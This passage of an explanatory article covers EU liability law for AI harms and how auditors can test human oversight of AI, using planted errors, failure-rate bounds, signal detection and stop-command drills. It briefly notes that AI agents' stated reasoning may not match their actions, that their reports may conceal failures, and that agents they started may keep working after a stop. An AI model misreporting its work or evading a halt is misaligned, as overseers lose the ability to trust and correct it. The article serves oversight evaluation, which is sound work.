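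The legal assumption is a bigger problem than the mathematics. Bauer verified the core of the argument in the proof-checking language Lean, but he knows of no court that has recognised human fallback as a legitimate interest. If courts refused to recognise it, the higher multiple would disappear from the model. He also chose the values from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from contracts. Companies might avoid the limit by writing the payment as a price adjustment.

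The model also doesn't test whether a promised payment makes human reviewers more attentive. It assumes that a company either maintains the reviewers' ability or abandons it. The payment goes to the client, so it would not compensate a job applicant whom the client wrongly rejected.

### Civil liability in the EU

People harmed by an AI system often have no contract with its maker or user, so they depend on civil liability law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports no planned replacement. Even if adopted, the draft would not have covered systems in which a human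 played a role, according to *Humanwashing*.

The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and EU countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even if they were not at fault, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

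The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and they must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

If defective software and a careless reviewing doctor together cause an injury, the directive also bars the manufacturer from using the doctor's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. National law may still let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. This protection doesn't depend on a contractual promise like the one the maker of IDx-DR gives clinics.

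An unforeseeable failure for which nobody is to blame may still leave the patient without compensation. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may restrict this defence, so the result in the scanner case could depend on where the hospital is.

The directive also does not cover many of the harms that oversight rules are meant to prevent. The pharmacist whose application a hiring tool wrongly rejected lost a chance to earn money, but she suffered no injury or property damage that the directive covers. She would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination or the right to compensation for breaches of the GDPR.

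The directive also does not generally apply to an organisation that only uses the system. If a hospital gives its radiologist three seconds to check each scan, a harmed patient would usually have to sue the hospital under national negligence law and prove that it was at fault, without the help the withdrawn directive would have provided.

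## What an evaluation must verify under each kind of rule

An evaluator, such as an auditor, a regulator or a member of the organisation's own staff, tries to find out whether human oversight will work before anyone is harmed, whereas courts mostly examine it afterwards. What the evaluator should test depends on what the rule requires.

Baum and Laux ask what happens if the person does nothing, and the answer helps an evaluator choose what to test. If no decision takes effect without the person, she tests how well that person reviews decisions. If the system carries on by itself, she must also find out how often anyone checks it and whether they can stop it in time. If nobody can intervene after authorising the system, as with a missile that cannot be recalled, she can test only the system and the decision to use it.

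| Kind of rule | Claim to test | Evidence | Measure | Typical false assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named person has real authority over the system | A drill in which she orders its suspension; past refusals | Time from her order to the suspension | Her name on an organisation chart |
| Responsibility | She had adequate information when she authorised its use | The file as it stood that day; an interview | Share of key facts and limits she can state correctly | Her signature on a long report |
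| Responsibility | The system behaves as she was told it would | Independent trials in realistic conditions; monitoring | Upper limit on the failure rate, with its confidence level | The seller's average accuracy |
| Responsibility | Records allow others to reconstruct what happened | An outsider's attempt to reconstruct random past cases | Share of cases reconstructed correctly | A large volume of logs |
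| Human step or power to intervene | People notice the system's errors | Cases with known or planted errors | Detection rate | Every case has an approval |
| Human step or power to intervene | They leave correct outputs alone | Cases known to be correct | False override rate | Many overrides, taken as a sign of care |
| Human step or power to intervene | They act before the harm occurs | Timed exercises at normal workload | Share of detected errors corrected in time | A good average response time |
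| Human step or power to intervene | The stop command works | Drills on the running system | Time to halt, and what the system does after the command | The system has a stop button |

### Why checklists are not enough

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has had suitable training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detected its errors and overrode its outputs when they should have. Checklists are much cheaper, but a system could pass every item even if its overseer detects no errors.

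The guiding questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* have the same limitation. One is whether overseers have received documentation or training on how the system works, which an employer could answer with an attendance list. Another is how overseers learn of anomalies. An evaluator can test this by causing a harmless anomaly and checking whether the overseer hears about it.

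Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear result for an ineffective arrangement. For systems that can do serious harm, it would be safer to run at least a small empirical test whatever the checklist shows.

They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can claim afterwards that almost any arrangement was the best possible. The evaluator should therefore set the pass mark before seeing the results. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO similarly expects a written test plan with the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

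The sample must include every kind of decision. In an example from the ICO, an automated hiring tool rates candidates, and a manager rubber-stamps the rejection of those it rates "red". Those rejections count as solely automated, even though the manager weighs up the successful candidates' scores, profiles and answers. An evaluator who looked only at the files of people who were hired would find careful human review and miss the automated rejections.

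### Testing whether someone can answer for the system

Suppose a hospital has made its chief of radiology responsible for the software that ranks head scans. An evaluator could test her authority by asking her to suspend the software for an hour on an ordinary afternoon. If the IT department refuses to act without the finance director's signature, she has less authority than the hospital's organization chart suggests.

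When several people are named as overseers, each may leave the work to the others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a template for documenting oversight and applies it to four uses of AI. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two designated overseers might each rely on the other in this way. An evaluator could ask such overseers separately which of them would suspend the system, and compare their answers.

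To test whether the head of radiology had adequate information, the evaluator needs the file as it stood on the day she authorised the software. Otherwise, hindsight could make a warning look obvious, or a later test could make her decision look better informed than it was. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* holds that accountability must rest with at least one person who has decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcomes. The evaluator could check the head of radiology's understanding by asking her to predict how the software would perform on, say, scans from the hospital's oldest machine, and then testing it on those scans.

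To test the records, the evaluator could pick 30 past rankings at random and ask an outsider to establish which software version produced each one, what data it used, who had authorised it and whether anyone changed the result. AI agents make this harder. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports may conceal failures. An investigator therefore needs both the agent's own account and a separate record of what it did.

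### How much system testing responsibility requires

If a rule only makes someone responsible, nobody has to look at individual outputs, so an error that testing missed can reach a patient directly. The responsible person also relies on test results to decide whether to use the system. Testing the system itself is therefore very important under this kind of rule.

If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 percent, 300 trials would all succeed only about 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure give a limit of 0.1 percent.

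A limit of 1 percent allows up to 100 failures in 10,000 uses. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the evaluator would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If the hospital tests ten near-identical images from each of 30 patients, it has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and 30 successes support an upper limit of about 10 percent on the failure rate. If all 300 scans come from its newest machine, they provide little evidence about its oldest one. Representative testing is even harder for weapons, because an enemy may look for conditions that the trials left out.

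The US directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to check test results before fielding, but it gives no number for the "sufficient confidence" it requires. According to the Department of Defense, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never engaging. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing research priorities, which include establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Until someone sets a threshold for a particular weapon, evaluators can report its failure rate but cannot say whether it has passed.

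Testing alone cannot rule out very rare disasters. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, the hospital would need about 300,000 trials without one, and a software update could make those results out of date. So the responsible person also needs a limit on the damage, such as the one-hour check on every scan, discussed earlier.

### Whether human review reduces errors

An evaluator of a human step needs to know how many errors remain after people have reviewed the outputs. This depends on four quantities:

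- *e*, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the detection rate
- *a*, the share of detected errors that people correct in time
- *f*, the false override rate

The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *da*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the AI's errors that nobody noticed or corrected in time. The second is the errors reviewers introduced by reversing correct outputs. The formula assumes that a correction produces the right answer, so if a doctor replaces a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, the evaluator should count the error as uncorrected.

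Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 2 percent are wrong. Reviewers check every decision, notice 40 percent of the errors and correct all of those in time. They also reverse 1 percent of the correct decisions.

| | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 80 |
| Errors that remain | 120 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers reverse | 98 |
| Final number of errors | 218 |

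A person checked every decision and corrected 80 of the 200 errors, but review raised the total to 218 because reviewers also changed 98 correct decisions to wrong ones. A log of corrections would make the reviewers look useful unless someone also checked whether their other reversals were right.

Review breaks even when the errors it corrects equal the errors it adds, so *eda* = (1 − *e*)*f*. The break-even false override rate is therefore

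*f* = *eda* / (1 − *e*)

In the example, the limit is 80 divided by 9,800, or about 0.8 percent. It gets stricter as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to reverse by mistake.

| Share of the AI's decisions that are wrong | Errors corrected in 10,000 decisions, at a 40% detection rate | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 4.4% |
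| 2% | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.04% |

For the knee-scan experiment described earlier, the formula gives a final error rate of up to 3.9 percent, close to the clinicians' actual rate of 3.6 percent.

Counting errors is fair only if they all do similar harm. In the 10,000 decisions, reviewers corrected 80 errors and added 98, so review is still worthwhile if the errors they correct would have been more than about 1.2 times as harmful, on average, as the ones they add. A missed bleed could easily be a hundred times worse than an unnecessary early look at a healthy patient's scan. In hiring, the harms are closer, because rejecting a good applicant hurts that person whether the software or the recruiter does it.

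Official and academic definitions of effective oversight also focus on harm. The EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, requires a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Both definitions imply a comparison with what would have happened without the reviewers, which evaluators cannot make by counting reviews.

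The formula also works for someone who only has the power to intervene, as long as the detection rate is calculated over all errors, including those she never looked at. Suppose a recruiter opens 20 of a day's 600 rejections, chosen at random, and notices 60 percent of the errors in those files. She detects 2 percent of all the errors. A test that showed her every error would measure how well she spots them but greatly overstate how much she protects applicants.

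Oversight needs a different test when a person reviews decisions only after someone complains. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of complaints alone, because people may not know about the process or may fear the consequences of using it. It recommends also checking how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether a different person re-examines the case.

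### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The simplest way to measure a detection rate is to plant errors in cases where the evaluator already knows the right answer. Evaluators call these seeded errors. For the scan software, the hospital could take old scans with confirmed bleeds, give them low rankings and see whether the doctors move them up.

Suppose a reviewer catches all 59 seeded errors in a test. If she normally missed 5 percent of such errors, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the reviewer's miss rate is below 5 percent. The same conclusion requires 93 seeded errors if she misses one, and 124 if she misses two.

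Collecting errors from ordinary work takes much longer than seeding them. If 2 percent of the AI's outputs are wrong, the evaluator would need about 2,950 cases to get 59 errors. She would also have to establish the right answer in all 2,950 to find the errors, whereas she already knows where the seeded ones are.

A reviewer who misses only 2 percent of errors on average would catch all 59 only 30 percent of the time, so requiring a perfect score would fail most such reviewers. A larger test that allows a few misses would be fairer. Often the evaluator will only want to estimate the reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 seeded errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 30 and 50 percent.

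The evaluator must measure false overrides too, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. To be 95 percent confident that the false override rate is below the break-even 0.8 percent in the earlier example, she would need the reviewer to assess about 370 correct outputs without overriding any. Overrides in normal work don't provide this rate unless someone checks which ones were right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* similarly argues that a high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, so evaluators should also read a sample of cases and the reviewers' reasons.

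Seeded errors are only useful if they resemble the system's real ones. Two different birthdays in an applicant's file are easier to spot than a foreign degree that the software misread, so a test full of conflicting birthdays would overstate the detection rate. Past failures make good seeds, but they don't cover undiscovered kinds of error.

The seeded errors must also be about as rare as errors in normal work, because people miss a larger share of rare targets. A reviewer who sees 59 errors among 100 cases will soon expect them. Suppose she handles 200 cases a day and the AI makes about four errors in them. The evaluator could add four more each day and finish in 15 working days. The reviewer would handle about 3,000 cases in that time, as many as the test would need without seeding, but the evaluator would have to establish the right answer for far fewer of them.

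An evaluation that spreads errors over many reviewers measures how reliable the group is, but not how reliable each reviewer is. For example, Anthropic's test of approval prompts gives a good estimate of how often people refuse a dangerous command, but it can't identify which people are reliable because it gave each person only one command.

Seeded errors must not cause real harm. The hospital should remove a planted scan before anyone treats the imaginary patient, and make sure the scan doesn't delay a real patient's care. An employer must stop a planted rejection before the software emails an applicant.

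### Reviewers who know about the test

Someone who knows that an evaluator is watching will probably take more care than usual, so an announced test mostly measures what she can do. A hidden test comes closer to measuring her usual behavior.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to give overseers certain abilities, so an announced trial is reasonable evidence about the system's design. If recruiters who are trying their best still miss most planted errors, that suggests the design is inadequate. But under Article 22 of the GDPR, a bank needs to know whether its staff influence ordinary decisions. An announced trial may not show this, because a loan officer who studies files carefully for an auditor may still copy the system's score the rest of the year.

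An organisation could tell reviewers that it plants errors throughout the year, without saying when or in which cases. This avoids deceiving staff about the practice, and any extra care they take becomes part of their normal work for as long as the planting continues. If the organisation stops planting errors, the detection rate it measured may not last.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, perhaps because they all lack a phone number or arrive on a Monday. The evaluator can look for signs of this by comparing how long reviewers spend on planted and ordinary cases, and by checking a random sample of ordinary decisions against the right answers. If reviewers caught 90 percent of planted errors but only 40 percent of the real ones in that sample, the planted errors were probably too easy or too recognisable.

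The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information if they disagree with the AI. This seems to test whether a reviewer sticks to a sound judgment under pressure, rather than whether she notices an error. A reviewer could do well on one and badly on the other, so an organisation with enough time should test both.

### Time to act and the stop command

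A reviewer who notices an error may still be too late to prevent the harm. Suppose a hiring tool waits 60 seconds before emailing each rejection, and recruiters take an average of 45 seconds to cancel a wrong one. Even with that average, a quarter of the cancellations could take longer than a minute, which would make *a* only 0.75. With the other figures from the earlier example, the final number of errors would rise from 218 to 238. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the share of responses that arrive in time under the reviewers' normal workload.

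The evaluator should test the stop command on the running system, not only in a demonstration. An AI agent that acts every five seconds will take about four more actions if it takes 20 seconds to halt. The evaluator should count those actions and check whether any other agents the agent started keep working. She should also check what the agent leaves unfinished, because an agent that stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment may pay again when restarted.

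The stop command also has to work when people are most likely to need it, such as when the system is overloaded or the network is failing. As with seeded errors, 59 successful stops out of 59 support a failure rate below 5 percent, and 300 out of 300 support a rate below about 1 percent. The drills should cover different faults, because 300 stops under normal conditions don't test whether the command works during a fault.

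### Signal detection and other published methods

A reviewer who reverses more outputs will usually catch more errors but also reverse more correct outputs. Signal detection theory distinguishes between her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (her sensitivity) and her general readiness to reverse them (her response bias). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

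In the basic version of the theory, each output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two bell curves overlap. She reverses an output if her suspicion passes a certain threshold. The evaluator can calculate both quantities from the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *f*:

- sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)
- threshold = −[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2

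Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. A higher threshold means she needs more evidence before reversing an output.

The reviewers in the earlier example had a detection rate of 40 percent and a false override rate of 1 percent, which gives a sensitivity of 2.07. The table shows what would happen to their 10,000 decisions if either their threshold or their sensitivity changed.

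| Reviewers | Sensitivity | Detection rate | False override rate | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.07 | 40% | 1% | 218 |
| More suspicious | 2.07 | 80% | 11% | About 1,110 |
| Less suspicious | 2.07 | 21% | 0.2% | About 178 |
| Better at telling wrong from right | 3.00 | 75% | 1% | 148 |

Telling the reviewers to be more suspicious could double their detection rate but make the final results five times worse. If all errors do equal harm, these reviewers would do better to intervene less. The AI is right 49 times for every time it is wrong, so they should reverse an output only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, that figure falls to about five. Better information or training could help reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones, which would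 let them catch more errors without adding false overrides.

These calculations assume that both curves have the same simple shape, which real reviewers may not match, particularly when errors are very rare. They also require someone to know which outputs were wrong. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions, and a system cannot always satisfy all of them. The evaluator must therefore choose a definition before planting an unfair decision, and she may need to plant a pattern across many decisions instead of a single unfair one.

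*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection to estimate how much a person contributes to decisions made with an automated classifier. Its ResQu model accounts for how well the person and the classifier each distinguish signals from noise, and for the value of each kind of right or wrong answer. The predicted contribution can differ from people's actual contribution and from how responsible they feel. If the classifier is much better than the person, she should usually follow it, so she may contribute little to decisions for which her employer holds her fully responsible.

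Other researchers focus on the conditions an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists enough power over the system, suitable access to information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Two of these researchers, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz, argued at a 2025 seminar that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, much of the same evidence would support claims of both responsibility and control. But a doctor who meets all these conditions may still miss 60 percent of the errors, so checking the conditions can't replace measuring the detection rate.

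They are more useful for explaining a bad result. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, are able to act, and have a workable way to do so. If recruiters overlook misread degrees because the screen never shows the certificate, training them won't help. If the certificate is on the screen but they don't open it, the cause could be the layout or their workload. The evaluator could change one at a time and repeat the test.

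Gaube and colleagues also set out three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. The first is that the person takes over when the system fails, which an evaluator can test with drills. The second is that the person detects errors, which requires a test with known or deliberately inserted errors. The third is that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, which requires testing the person, the AI and the two together on the same cases.

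*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) lists further measures proposed at the 2025 seminar, including overseers' knowledge and mental workload, the cost of oversight, how long overseers take to resolve a problem, and how closely they follow the agreed procedure. These can help an organisation compare two designs that catch the same number of errors. None of them shows that oversight works, because a calm, knowledgeable reviewer could follow a bad procedure perfectly.

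Empirical testing needs expertise that many small companies lack, and the results may not apply in another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum also leave open how often an organisation should repeat the tests, for instance after a system update or a change of staff. A practical compromise would be to run a full test before first use, plant a few errors every month afterwards, and repeat the full test if the detection rate falls.

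### One system under both tests

Suppose two hospitals use the same software to rank head scans.

The first hospital easily passes a test of assigned responsibility. Its head of radiology has full authority over the software and has suspended it once. Before authorising it, she tested it on 3,000 representative scans from the hospital's own machines. It ranked 15 of them (0.5 percent) wrongly, so she can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 0.8 percent. When an evaluator picks 30 past rankings at random, an outsider can reconstruct all of them.

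This arrangement fails a test of human control. The doctor on duty at night sees only the scan at the top of the queue, and she catches four of 59 planted errors. When the evaluator asks her to stop the software, she needs 40 minutes to reach someone who can.

The second hospital has an older scanner that leaves streaks on some images. These cause the software to rank 4 percent of scans wrongly, but doctors can see the streaks easily. A doctor must confirm every ranking before it takes effect. This hospital passes a test of human control because the doctors catch 90 of 100 planted errors in time, wrongly change 0.2 percent of correct rankings and can stop the software within ten seconds.

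But the hospital fails a test of responsibility. The manager who authorised the software retired in the spring, and nobody replaced him. He had seen only the seller's accuracy figures, which came from newer scanners than the hospital's. The hospital also overwrites its logs every week, so nobody can tell which version of the software ranked a scan last month.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
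|---|---|---|
| The software's errors in 10,000 rankings | 50 | 400 |
| Errors that doctors correct | Almost none | 360 |
| Correct rankings that doctors change | Almost none | About 19 |
| Final errors | About 50 | About 59 |
| Assigned responsibility | Passes | Fails |
| Human control | Fails | Passes |

Patients at both hospitals currently face a similar risk of a wrong ranking, but the next fault could affect them differently. If an update makes the software miss large, obvious bleeds, the second hospital's doctors will probably notice that night, while the first hospital may not find out until its next audit. If the update causes errors that doctors can't see, the second hospital's review may not help, and nobody there has the job of comparing the rankings with final diagnoses. When a patient is harmed there, the hospital's records may name only the doctor who confirmed the ranking.
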